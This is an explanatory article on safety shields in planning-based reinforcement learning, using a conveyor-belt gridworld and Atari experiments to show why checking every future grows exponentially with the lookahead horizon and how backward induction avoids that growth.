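# The computational cost of lookahead safety checks in planning-based reinforcement learning

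## What does a lookahead safety check ask before an agent acts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors do too much damage to be worth learning from, and a body of research called safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent them. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort its methods into three groups: shaping the reward so that unsafe actions earn little, adding a second quantity that the agent must keep low, and shielding. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an action that fails a safety check. A lookahead check examines the possible futures from a particular state, up to some number of steps. The number of futures can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so these checks can require a great deal of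 computation. The amount depends first of all on what the check tests for, and papers on shielding use the word "safe" for several different conditions.

### A robot beside a conveyor belt

Most of this literature models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action (or a distribution over actions) in each state.

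In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) illustrate the problem with short lookahead with a drawing of a robot in a gridworld, a floor divided into cells, where a conveyor belt runs into acid. A smaller version, with a slippery floor added to introduce chance, has seven states: a dock, an edge cell beside the belt, three belt cells, the acid and a goal.

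- At the edge the robot has three actions. *Back* takes it to the dock. *Along* takes it past the belt to the goal with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it slips onto the first belt cell. *On* puts it on the first belt cell for certain.
- At the dock it can *stay*, or go *forward* to the edge.
- On the belt every action has the same result, because the belt is stronger than the robot: one cell further per step, and after the third cell the acid.
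- The goal and the acid are final.

Each state is labeled safe or unsafe. Only the acid is unsafe; the belt cells count as safe because a robot standing on one has not yet come to harm. A trace is one possible sequence of states and actions, such as edge, *on*, belt 1, *stay*, belt 2. A rollout is a trace produced by running a simulator or a learned model forward. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps a check covers. Suppose the robot has already learned a policy. Because the reward is at the goal, the policy is to take *forward* at the dock and *along* at the edge.

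### A shield solved in advance

The best-known shield looks ahead before the agent starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds it from a safety specification and an abstraction. The specification describes which traces the designer allows, and every forbidden trace must violate it at some finite point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. The specification can include a simple rule such as "never enter the acid", or a rule that depends on earlier events, such as "a valve, once opened, stays open for three seconds". The abstraction is a coarser model of the environment that keeps what matters for safety. It may include behaviour that never occurs in the real environment, but it must not omit behaviour that can occur.

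Alshiekh and colleagues turn the safety specification and an abstraction of the environment into finite automata and combine them into a two-player safety game. In each round the environment picks the next observation, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if play never enters an unsafe state. The environment may pick any observation the abstraction permits, however unlikely, so probabilities don't affect the game. Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. If the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, this counts as a win for the system, so the guarantee no longer holds from that point.

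Könighofer and colleagues describe the solution as a backward traversal. It starts from the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set collected so far, whatever the agent does. It stops when no more states qualify, and it takes time linear in the size of the game graph. On the factory floor, the traversal starts with the acid and adds belt 3, then belt 2 and then belt 1. It doesn't add the edge, because *back* always leads from there to the dock. The winning region is therefore the dock, the edge and the goal.

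In each state, the shield allows the actions that lead into the winning region whatever the environment does next. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) writes this filter as a map from states to sets of actions. A preemptive shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and overrides any choice that is not on the list. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this filter is the least restrictive one that enforces the specification in every environment consistent with the abstraction.

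Even the least restrictive check can be very restrictive. At the edge, the list contains only *back*, because *along* sometimes ends on the belt, and in the game an action that sometimes ends there counts the same as one that always does. The robot therefore stays safe but never reaches the goal.

Alshiekh and colleagues apply the same planning ahead to a more practical case, a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, water enters at up to 2 litres a second, and the inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve above level 93. Level 94 is safe in itself, but opening the valve there commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could bring the level to the forbidden 100. Each decision is a lookup once the shield has been computed, which took less than a second for the tank and two seconds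 for a 9-by-9 gridworld with walls and bombs.

Instead of computing safety in advance, a shield can simulate forward from the current state before each action. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to Atari 2600 games, whose rules are built into an emulator and provide no compact model to solve beforehand. The shield labels states using the life counter, the score or the pixels on the screen, runs the emulator forward for up to $H$ steps, and forbids actions that have no safe continuation. It needs no abstraction and does no computation for states that the agent never visits. However, it must repeat the simulation during play, and it cannot account for anything after step $H$.

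### Four questions under one name

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, and let $T_H(s,a)$ be the set of $H$-step traces that start in state $s$ with action $a$ and have positive probability under some choice of later actions. Action $a$ counts as the first of the $H$ steps. A check can then test any of the following.

**Is every future safe?**

$$\forall \tau \in T_H(s,a)\;\; \forall t \le H:\; s_t \notin U$$

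**Does some safe continuation exist?**

$$\exists \tau \in T_H(s,a)\;\; \forall t \le H:\; s_t \notin U$$

**How likely is a violation if the agent follows its current policy after this action?**

$$p^{\pi}_H(s,a) = \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\left(\exists t \le H:\, s_t \in U \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\right)$$

**How likely is a violation if all later choices are the safest available?**

$$p^{\min}_H(s,a) = \min_{\pi'} \; p^{\pi'}_H(s,a)$$

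The minimum looks as if it required a search over all policies, but a recursion computes it one step at a time. Let $v_h(s)$ be the smallest achievable probability of a violation within $h$ steps from $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For a safe state, $v_0(s) = 0$ and

$$v_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{h-1}(s'), \qquad p^{\min}_H(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{H-1}(s').$$

For *along* at the edge with a horizon of six this gives $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, because the goal is harmless and a robot on belt 1 reaches the acid within the remaining five steps. The full set of answers at the edge, for $H = 6$, is this:

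| Action at the edge | Every future safe? | Some future safe? | Risk under the current policy | Risk under the safest later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *back* | no | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| *along* | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *on* | no | no | 1 | 1 |

*Back* fails the strictest test because the robot could return from the dock, step onto the belt and reach the acid at exactly step six. A shield that required every possible future to be safe would block all three actions, leaving the robot with none to take. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) considered a similar probabilistic test, which assumes the worst possible decisions after the candidate action. They set it aside because it can also leave a state with no permitted action and may restrict the agent too much.

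The existence of one safe trace is a much weaker condition than winning the safety game. *Along* meets the weaker condition because the robot may be lucky, but the agent does not choose whether it slips. Winning the safety game means that the agent has a strategy that stays safe under every outcome, so $p^{\min}$ is zero at every horizon. One safe trace shows only that $p^{\min}_H$ is below one. In a deterministic environment the difference disappears, because the agent can follow any trace it finds.

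Giacobbe and colleagues describe two different shields. Their introduction describes one that picks an action "whose traces are all labelled as safe", while their formal definition requires only one safe path. The formal version is the sensible one for Atari, where the game dynamics are deterministic once the starting conditions are fixed. On a slippery floor, the same rule would let the robot go *along* at any slip probability below one.

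The two probabilities also differ for *back*. Goodall and Belardinelli estimate the risk under the current policy, which makes *back* no better than *along* because the policy would drive the robot out of the dock again and past the belt. Jansen and colleagues score actions by the minimal risk, which is zero for *back*. The better measure depends on who makes the later decisions. The current-policy estimate is too high if the shield will intervene again, and the minimum is too low if the agent keeps taking risks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both quantities, as probabilities of staying safe for $h$ steps.

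A safety check based on probability also needs a threshold to block actions, and that threshold determines whether the robot ever gets to work. Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one. They choose a $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and allow an action if $\delta \cdot p^{\min}_H(s,a)$ is no larger than the smallest $p^{\min}_H$ available in that state. At the edge the smallest value is zero, so every positive $\delta$ blocks *along*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a fixed ceiling $\varepsilon$ on the minimal risk, and a ceiling of 0.1 lets the robot through. If no action is safe enough, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows actions within a set margin of the safest.

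### Bounded safety, and the robot that passes

Bounded safety is the requirement that no unsafe state occurs within the next $H$ steps. For a state $s$ and a policy $\pi$ it reads

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\left(s_t \notin U \text{ for all } t \le H \mid s_0 = s\right) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ the requirement holds with certainty, and with a larger $\varepsilon$ it holds with at least the stated probability. Under its learned policy and a horizon of four, the robot at the edge satisfies the requirement for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but violates it for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Goodall and Belardinelli set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and the horizon to 30 steps, about two seconds of play. Under the definition in Giacobbe and colleagues, if no safe path of length $H$ exists, any action counts as bounded safe and the shield returns control to the original policy.

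The probabilistic version limits only the risk looking forward from one state, so a shield that applies the full limit again at every step can let the total risk climb well past it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a 10 percent limit for the whole run. At each step, the agent chooses between an action with a 10 percent risk and one with no risk. The risky action passes the minimal-risk test every time, because the agent could choose the risk-free action at every later step. An agent that takes the risky action four times runs a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34 percent.

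A shield works better when it tracks the risks already taken, but no record of them, however detailed, lets it guarantee safety without ever blocking a safe policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. Chance sends the agent to one of two states, each with one ruinous action and one harmless action, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy can take the ruinous action in one of the states and stay within the limit, but not in both. The shield observes only the state that came up and cannot distinguish between these policies, so it must either block some safe policies or let an unsafe one through.

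The conveyor belt example also shows that a check can miss danger beyond its horizon, even when it requires certainty. Suppose the robot is at the edge and the horizon is three. If it steps *on*, three steps bring it to belt 3, which is still labelled "safe". Within the horizon, every future is safe, a safe future exists, and both probabilities are zero. The action therefore passes on all four questions, although it kills the robot one step later. A check with the same horizon at belt 1 does find the acid, but by then every action leads there. With a horizon of two, the check misses the acid even at belt 1.

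*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls such states irrecoverable because every sequence of actions from them ends in a violation, though they are not violations themselves. Its method assumes there is a number $H^*$ such that any $H^*$ actions from an irrecoverable state reach a violation. On the three-cell belt $H^*$ is 3, so the check at the edge needs four steps, one to board and three to ride. A thirty-cell belt would need thirty-one steps. The designer can't tell from the outcome of a shorter check that it is too short without adding something from outside the check, such as a policy known to keep the robot safe indefinitely.

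Tasks differ widely in how far ahead a safety check must look. In the Atari game Assault, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and holding fire on the last frame before overheating is enough to prevent it. In Bowling, Giacobbe and colleagues point out, the player makes the throw that misses every pin hundreds of frames before the miss. Their shield with a horizon of five removed all violations of the properties whose causes always lie within the last ten frames, for both agents they tested, but it could not look far enough ahead to prevent the misses in Bowling. Jansen and colleagues found a similar limit in Pac-Man with a horizon of ten. Against three or four ghosts, the shield often saved the player from immediate capture but could not keep it from being surrounded. The shielded agent won 7 percent of its training games against three ghosts and none against four.

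A safety game has no horizon, so it does not miss violations that lie beyond one. When a check computes probabilities, though, removing the horizon often makes the result useless. Jansen and colleagues note that the chance of a violation over an unlimited run is often one, and that errors in an approximate model accumulate as the horizon grows. They chose a finite horizon for these reasons and because it leaves fewer states to analyse.

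### Where the futures come from

Every one of these formulas refers to what may happen next, and a check needs some source for that.

With a known transition model, the shield has the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, or at least the list of possible outcomes. It can then compute exact answers to all four questions, and it can work backwards from the unsafe states as well as forwards from the current one. In practice, a model treated as known is often an estimate. Jansen and colleagues, for example, counted the ghosts' moves in small mazes, turned the counts into probabilities, and then applied exact verification to the resulting MDP.

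A black-box simulator, such as the Atari emulator, returns the next state for a given state and action but does not expose its rules, so the shield can only run it forward. If the simulator is deterministic and the shield can restart it from the current state, the shield can answer the safety question exactly up to the horizon by trying every action sequence. If outcomes are random, a rollout that ends in a violation proves that a violation is possible, but a thousand safe rollouts do not prove that it is impossible. They only let the shield estimate the probability of a violation.

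A learned model is another step removed from the real environment. Goodall and Belardinelli train a world model, a neural network that predicts compact internal states instead of whole images, and run their rollouts inside it. Their statistical guarantee assumes rollouts from the true dynamics, and they leave a bound for the learned dynamics to future work. If the factory robot's training data contained no slip, the model could put the risk of *along* at zero, and a longer horizon would not correct the error. Exact methods have the same weakness. Könighofer and colleagues stress that any shield's guarantee is relative to the model used to build it.

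## Why does checking every future grow exponentially with the horizon?

Even a shield with a perfect model has to check the futures that the model allows. In the most favourable case, the environment is deterministic and the shield has an exact simulator that it can restart from the current state. Only the agent's actions are then uncertain, but the number of possible action sequences still grows exponentially with the horizon.

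### Counting action sequences

Suppose $|A|$ actions are available at every step. One step ahead there are $|A|$ futures. Each of them continues in $|A|$ ways, which makes $|A|^2$ for two steps, and for $H$ steps the number of action sequences is

$$|A|^H.$$

Adding one step to the horizon multiplies the number of sequences by $|A|$, however long the horizon was before.

Atari games have 18 actions, because the joystick has nine positions and the player can press the button or leave it alone in each. Five steps ahead there are $18^5 = 1{,}889{,}568$ sequences, and ten steps ahead there are about 3.6 trillion. Many of these sequences begin in the same way, and a shield that saves the simulator's state at each fork runs each shared beginning only once. The total number of simulated steps is then

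$$|A| + |A|^2 + \dots + |A|^H = \frac{|A|\,(|A|^H - 1)}{|A| - 1}.$$

For $H = 5$, this takes about 2 million steps, whereas replaying every sequence from the start would take 9.4 million. The saving barely affects the growth, because about 94 percent of the remaining steps are in the last layer of the tree.

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced the software that connects learning agents to the Atari emulator. It plays 60 frames a second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed. If one step is one frame, a full check before a single action takes this long at full speed:

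| Horizon | Action sequences | Simulated steps | Time at 6,000 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 3 milliseconds |
| 3 | 5,832 | 6,174 | 1 second |
| 5 | 1,889,568 | 2,000,718 | 5.6 minutes |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 20 years |

Computers have become faster since 2012, but a computer 18 times as fast looks only one step further in the same time.

Bellemare and colleagues calculate that looking one second ahead would take $18^{60}$ simulation steps, or about $10^{75}$. They also tested an exhaustive search that chose an action every five frames, with a budget of 100,000 simulation steps per frame. It could look about a third of a second ahead, which is only four decisions but already allows $18^4 = 104{,}976$ sequences. In many games this was enough to collect immediate rewards and avoid death, but little else. In Seaquest, where the player must pick up a swimmer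 and surface before the air runs out, the exhaustive search scored 288 points and the best learning agent scored 665.

The figure of $18^H$ is an upper bound, and a loose one for most games. Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, enumerated the first million distinct states of 103 games and estimated how many new states follow from each state on average. The median was 1.19. Some games use only a few of the 18 actions, many ignore the player's input for long stretches, as Q\*bert does during a jump, and different action sequences often lead to the same state. The average was 3.61 in Assault and 7.15 in Double Dunk, a basketball game. At that rate, five steps in Double Dunk lead to roughly 19,000 new states. The number of states still grows exponentially for any average above one, and a shield benefits from these lower averages only if it recognises states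 it has already examined, which plain enumeration of sequences does not do.

### Chance multiplies the count again

Now let each action have $b$ possible outcomes, as *along* has two on the slippery floor. Each step then has $|A|\,b$ continuations. Papers on planning call a trace a history, and the number of histories is

$$(|A|\,b)^H.$$

Atari games are deterministic once they have started, but researchers often add randomness so that agents cannot memorise a winning sequence. Giacobbe and colleagues describe two common methods. With "sticky actions", the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, often with a probability of 25 percent, so $b$ is 2. With random frame skips, it repeats each action three, four or five times with equal probability, so $b$ is 3. Eighteen actions with three outcomes each give $54^5$, or about 459 million, histories at a horizon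 of five, which is 243 times the deterministic count.

In a deterministic emulator, simulating an action once is also enough to establish its result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a planning algorithm, the Brute, that relies on this. It stores a tree of everything it has tried, and one sample of each action at each node gives the exact return up to that point. In a random environment, the Brute has to estimate the probability of each outcome from repeated visits.

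### Histories and plans

A history is one course that events may take. A contingent plan specifies an action for every situation the agent might face. For example, a plan might be to go *along*, then do one thing after a slip and another after a clean passage. The number of histories and the number of contingent plans grow at very different rates, though the two are easy to confuse.

With two actions, two possible outcomes per action and a horizon of three steps, there are $(2 \times 2)^3 = 64$ histories. A plan specifies one action for the first step, one for each of the two outcomes of that step, and one for each of the four combinations of outcomes after the second step. That is seven choices between two actions, so there are $2^7 = 128$ plans. Each plan contains eight histories, one for each possible sequence of three outcomes.

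*Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) draws this seven-node tree as its example of a plan and gives the general count:

$$|A|^{\,(b^H - 1)/(b - 1)}.$$

The horizon now sits in an exponent of an exponent, and the number of plans is therefore doubly exponential. For two actions and two outcomes:

| Horizon | Histories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
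| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 |
| 4 | 256 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2,147,483,648 |

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) counts plans that may also depend on the agent's own earlier actions, which gives a larger number, again doubly exponential. Both works deal with teams of agents, each acting on its own observations. A shield for a single agent that sees the state can avoid doubly exponential growth. To win the safety game, the agent needs a plan whose histories are all safe. What the agent does after a slip doesn't affect what happens if it doesn't slip, so the shield can choose the best action separately at each point of the tree, working back from the last step. The recursion for $v_h(s)$ does this and, even without shortcuts, visits each history only once, so the work of a full check grows only singly exponentially with the horizon.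 At a horizon of five, that means 1,024 histories instead of 2.1 billion plans.

### A shield that tries the agent's own policy first

Giacobbe and colleagues hoped that their bounded-prescience shield would rarely need to search the whole tree. They use "prescience" to mean lookahead. In their short conference version, published in May 2021, they compare the method to a rudimentary chess program that considers every combination of moves up to some depth. The Atari software can save and restore the full state of a game, including its memory and registers, so the shield can try a sequence of actions and then return to the state where it started.

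Before each action it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the agent's own policy forward for up to $H$ steps and labels every state on the way as safe or unsafe.
2. If all of them are safe, it restores the game and lets the agent's action through.
3. If one is unsafe, it rolls the emulator back and explores other actions, looking for a path of $H$ steps without an unsafe state.
4. Among the actions that begin such a path, it takes the one the agent ranks highest. The agents in the study are neural networks that score every available action, so there is always a ranking.
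5. If no action begins a safe path, it returns the decision to the original policy.

In Freeway, where a bird has to cross a busy road, the shield allows both *up* and *down* while the lane ahead is clear and blocks *up* when a car is about to pass.

As long as the agent's policy is safe, a check at $H = 5$ takes at most five emulator steps, compared with 2 million for the full tree. The shield also stores the unsafe paths it finds and reuses them at the next time step, since it has already begun to explore the futures that remain after the agent moves.

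### Allowing an action is cheap, forbidding it is not

The shortcut works when a safe path exists, because the shield can stop as soon as it finds one, and that list of $H$ actions is the proof. If no safe path exists, the shield has to rule out every sequence of $H$ actions.

Suppose one sequence in a thousand is safe. A search that picks sequences at random needs about a thousand attempts on average to find one. If no sequence is safe, the same search at $H = 5$ may have to check all 1,889,568 before it can stop. Forbidding only the agent's preferred action takes 18 times fewer checks, because the shield has to rule out only the 104,976 sequences that begin with that action.

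How bad this gets depends on when the violations occur. A path that turns unsafe at step $k$ takes all its $|A|^{H-k}$ continuations with it, so if each of the 18 actions kills the player at once, the search is over after 18 steps. The expensive situations are those in which disaster is certain but distant. The conveyor belt is an extreme case: from the first cell of a thirty-cell belt, every sequence ends in the acid, and none of them does so before the thirtieth step. With three actions per cell there are about 206 trillion sequences, and a search that treats each one as new has to follow them all to the end. (A search that noticed that all three actions lead to the same cell would need thirty steps.)

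The shield is therefore slowest when the agent is in the most danger. This delay is harmless in an emulator, which waits for the shield to finish, but a vehicle keeps moving while its shield computes. If the longest search finds no safe path, the shield reverts to the original policy, so the computation leaves the agent's action unchanged. The shield does not look for the action that would postpone the violation longest.

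The formal definition requires one safe path, but the introduction requires all traces after an action to be safe. The conference version repeats the wording about all traces, while the conference poster agrees with the formal definition, since its shield intervenes only when the agent's action "unavoidably leads to unsafe state". Requiring all traces to be safe would reverse the asymmetry. A single bad trace would be enough to block an action, but allowing an action would mean checking everything that could follow it. Since most of an agent's actions are fine, the stricter shield would have to do nearly the full check at almost every step. Trying the agent's own policy first would save nothing, so the algorithm is efficient only under the formal definition.

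When outcomes are random, even allowing an action takes a lot of computation, because the shield must find a plan that stays safe under every combination of outcomes. With $b$ possible outcomes per step, a plan of $H$ steps has $b^H$ combinations. For three outcomes and five steps, confirming that a single plan is safe means checking 243 combinations, in addition to the computation needed to find the plan.

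### What the shield repaired in Atari games

Giacobbe and colleagues first measured how safe Atari agents are without shielding. They wrote 43 safety properties for about thirty games, from "do not lose a life" to game-specific rules such as not stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk. They concede that the choice of properties is highly subjective, and that the labels based on screen pixels took the most work and are the most prone to mistakes. They started with 29 published learning algorithms, kept the best performers that had trained agents available (Ape-X, A3C, IQN and Rainbow), and added the older DQN for comparison. Some algorithms had more than one implementation, so they tested seven agents in total.

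Each agent played each game from 30 starting states, which the researchers created by letting the game run for different numbers of frames before handing over control. A trained agent always picks the same action in the same situation, and the game always responds in the same way, so each starting state has exactly one future and there is no tree to search. The 301 combinations of agent and property required 30 traces each, about 9,000 in all, and the computation grows only linearly with the length of the game. The exponential growth comes from checking every sequence of actions the agent could take.

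In 72 of the 301 analyses, the agent satisfied the property from all 30 starting states. In most analyses, it violated the property from every starting state or from none. All seven agents violated 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties held for every agent. Safer agents tended to score higher (the correlation was 0.69), but none of the algorithms reached a safety score of 50 percent. These figures cover 30 starts per game and don't measure play under sticky actions or random frame skips, which the tests left out.

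They then shielded two of the agents, DQN and IQN, with a horizon of five, which removed all the violations with recent causes. A horizon of three was enough for the properties they considered simple. The shield also helped with some harder properties that an agent had already satisfied from most starting states, where it only had to correct occasional mistakes.

The shield's five-step lookahead made no difference for many other properties. For DQN, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every trace both with and without the shield, and for IQN, 21 did. Mean reward rose only marginally with the shield, which Giacobbe and colleagues offer as a reason why training for reward does not remove these violations.

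They also plotted the shield's computation against the horizon, along with the properties first satisfied at each horizon, and reported that the computation grows exponentially. In their conclusion, they nevertheless call it minimal. Both statements can be true because a five-step shield takes little computation compared with retraining an agent, and the agent's own policy is safe most of the time. The measured curve averages over many easy moments and a few hard ones, so it should lie well below $18^H$, but it is still exponential. The scripts in their public code, *bounded-prescience*, also search no deeper than five steps.

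The paper does not state whether a step is a single frame or one decision by the agent, so those five steps could cover a twelfth of a second of playing time, or a third of a second if each step is a decision lasting four frames.

The counting argument does not depend on these experimental results, which date from 2021 and which no independent team appears to have repeated. The conference version differs slightly from the full one, with 42 properties and six agents. The closest follow-up, by Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), reuses the safety labels for a small set of games but replaces the emulator with a learned model, partly to look further than five steps ahead. Later shields also reach longer horizons by not enumerating every future. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a learned estimate of future danger and tests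 horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps in simulated terrain. A horizon of 25 was the most consistent choice, because at 50 the shield could become too cautious.

### Why Bowling is out of reach

Giacobbe and colleagues estimate that preventing a miss in Bowling would require a horizon of hundreds of frames, because the check has to start before the ball leaves the player's hand and continue until it passes the pins.

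In Bowling, a good throw is easy to check even over a few hundred frames. The shield simulates the agent's policy until pins fall, then allows the action, which takes a fraction of a second at the emulator's full speed. If the throw is bad, the shield has to roll back and search for a better sequence of actions. Bowling uses six joystick actions, so a horizon of 200 frames has $6^{200}$ possible sequences, about $10^{156}$. An agent that acts only on every fourth frame makes 50 decisions in that time, which still leaves about $10^{39}$ sequences.

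The order of the search matters because almost all of the tree consists of action sequences that differ only after the ball is thrown, when nothing the player does can change the result. A search that undoes the latest choice first begins by varying what the player does just before the ball reaches the pins. It must try every such variation, then every variation of the earlier choices made while the ball was rolling, before it tries a different throw.

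Nelson's measurements show how much of this growth comes from reaching the same states repeatedly. In Bowling, each state leads to only 1.04 new states on average, and at that rate the first million distinct states cover about 270 frames from the start of the game. Counting a million states took about 50 minutes of processor time per game on average, which is far too slow to repeat before every action but still feasible, unlike enumerating $10^{156}$ sequences.

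## Is the exponential cost unavoidable?

Bowling has far fewer states than action sequences, so a check might be able to run quickly without going through the huge number of futures one by one. Whether this is possible depends on what information the shield has about the environment. If it can only run a simulator, then in some environments no method is faster than an exponential search. If it has a table of all states and transitions, it can avoid that search, provided the table is small enough to store and process.

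### A tree with one hidden leaf

In a deterministic environment where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the states form a tree with $|A|^H$ leaves after $H$ steps. Suppose every state before the last step is safe and at most one leaf is safe. The shield must decide whether a safe continuation exists using only a black-box simulator and the safety labels of the states it visits.

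Suppose the shield returns "no" while one leaf is still unvisited. Its observations so far fit two trees, one with no safe leaf and one in which only the unvisited leaf is safe. The shield returns "no" for both trees, so it is wrong about the second. Because the path to a leaf gives no information about whether the leaf is safe, a shield that is never wrong must visit all $|A|^H$ leaves, in whatever order, before it can return "no".

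Choosing leaves at random doesn't help much. If the safe leaf is in a random position, a shield that visits $q$ different leaves finds it with probability $q/|A|^H$, so it must visit half the leaves to have an even chance of success. With 18 actions and five steps, that is 944,784 leaves.

If the labels are reversed, so that every leaf is safe except possibly one, a safe continuation is easy to find because at least one of any two leaves is safe. But a shield that requires every future to be safe must visit every leaf before allowing an action, by the same argument as before.

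The hidden unsafe leaf matters less if chance picks the branches. With two equally likely outcomes per step and 20 steps, a particular leaf comes up about once in a million runs, so a shield that tolerates a 1 percent risk can ignore it. Tolerance doesn't help with the hidden safe leaf when the agent picks the branches. The smallest achievable risk, $p^{\min}_H$, is 0 if the safe leaf exists and 1 if it doesn't, so even a rough estimate of $p^{\min}_H$ would tell the two trees apart, and it therefore takes exponentially many simulator calls. (Estimating the risk of one fixed policy is much easier, because the policy has already picked the branches.)

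### Sampling removes the number of states but not the horizon

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, used a hidden leaf to prove a lower bound for agents that collect rewards. In their setting a reward counts for less the later it arrives, shrinking by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ at each step. They take a tree with two actions per state and put the only reward on one random leaf. The depth is

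$$H = \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log \gamma},$$

the number of steps after which discounting has reduced a reward of 1 to $\varepsilon$. They call this the $\varepsilon$-horizon time. For any algorithm that uses only a simulator and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total reward from every state, there is an MDP on which it makes at least on the order of $2^H$ simulator calls. The tree is deterministic, so chance is not the source of the difficulty.

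The same paper contains a positive result, which is better known. In many environments, one action can have millions of possible outcomes, or infinitely many, and a search that lists them all can't complete even its first step. The sparse-sampling algorithm looks at a few of them:

1. From the current state, it calls the simulator $C$ times for each of the $k$ actions.
2. It does the same from every state that comes back, and continues to depth $H$.
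3. Working back from the leaves, it scores each action by the average over its $C$ samples and gives each state the score of its best action.

The running time is of order $(kC)^H$. Both $C$ and the depth $H$ depend on the required accuracy, the discount factor and the largest reward, but not on the number of states, which may be infinite. The algorithm needs only an average over the possible outcomes of an action, and a small sample can estimate that average well even though it represents the full range of outcomes poorly.

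The formulas for $C$ and $H$ show how far this guarantee is from practical use. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), the proof requires a tree 79 levels deep, with about 55 billion samples of each action at every node. Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, where errors affect the first decision less. One such scheme reduces the running time to the square root of the original, which is still exponential in the depth.

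For a fixed discount factor, their lower bound grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, while their upper bound grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, faster than any power. They left closing this gap as an open problem. Both bounds apply to arbitrary MDPs, so extra assumptions can lead to better bounds. For example, *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) proves bounds polynomial in the horizon when, among other conditions, different actions lead to sufficiently similar states.

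Bounded safety has no discounting, because an accident at step 20 is as bad as one at step 2. Kearns and colleagues note that their results extend to undiscounted problems with a fixed horizon, and Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search*, prove a version for two-player games of a given depth. With $c$ samples per action, an error of at most $\lambda$ per level and values no larger than $v_{\max}$, the probability that the estimate at depth $d$ is off by more than $\lambda d$ is at most

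$$(2c|A|)^d \, \exp\!\left(\frac{-\lambda^2 c}{2 v_{\max}^2}\right).$$

This formula applies to a safety check if a violation has the value 1 and a safe trace the value 0. With 18 actions and five steps of lookahead, the shield would need about 430,000 samples of each action at every node to estimate the smallest achievable risk to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Sticky actions have only two outcomes, so examining both takes far less computation. Sparse sampling is worth considering only when there are too many outcomes to list. Lanctot and colleagues found that surprisingly small samples were enough to play dice and board games well, but a shield needs stronger evidence than good average play, because a small sample may miss a rare disaster.

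### Working backwards through a table

When the shield has the transition probabilities, it can apply the recursion for $v_h(s)$, the smallest achievable risk within $h$ steps, to all states at once. This method, called backward induction, fills in a table row by row, starting from $h = 0$ and computing each row from the one before. On the factory floor with the three-cell conveyor belt, the rows are:

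| Steps left | Dock | Edge | Belt 1 | Belt 2 | Belt 3 | Acid | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in the safety game, the danger spreads back along the belt one cell at a time and never reaches the edge. The row for four steps is the same as the row for three, so all later rows are the same too. The computation can therefore stop there, however long the horizon is.

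To fill in one entry, the shield considers $|A|$ actions and adds up at most $b$ outcomes for each. For $|S|$ states and $H$ rows, the number of operations is therefore about

$$H\,|S|\,|A|\,b.$$

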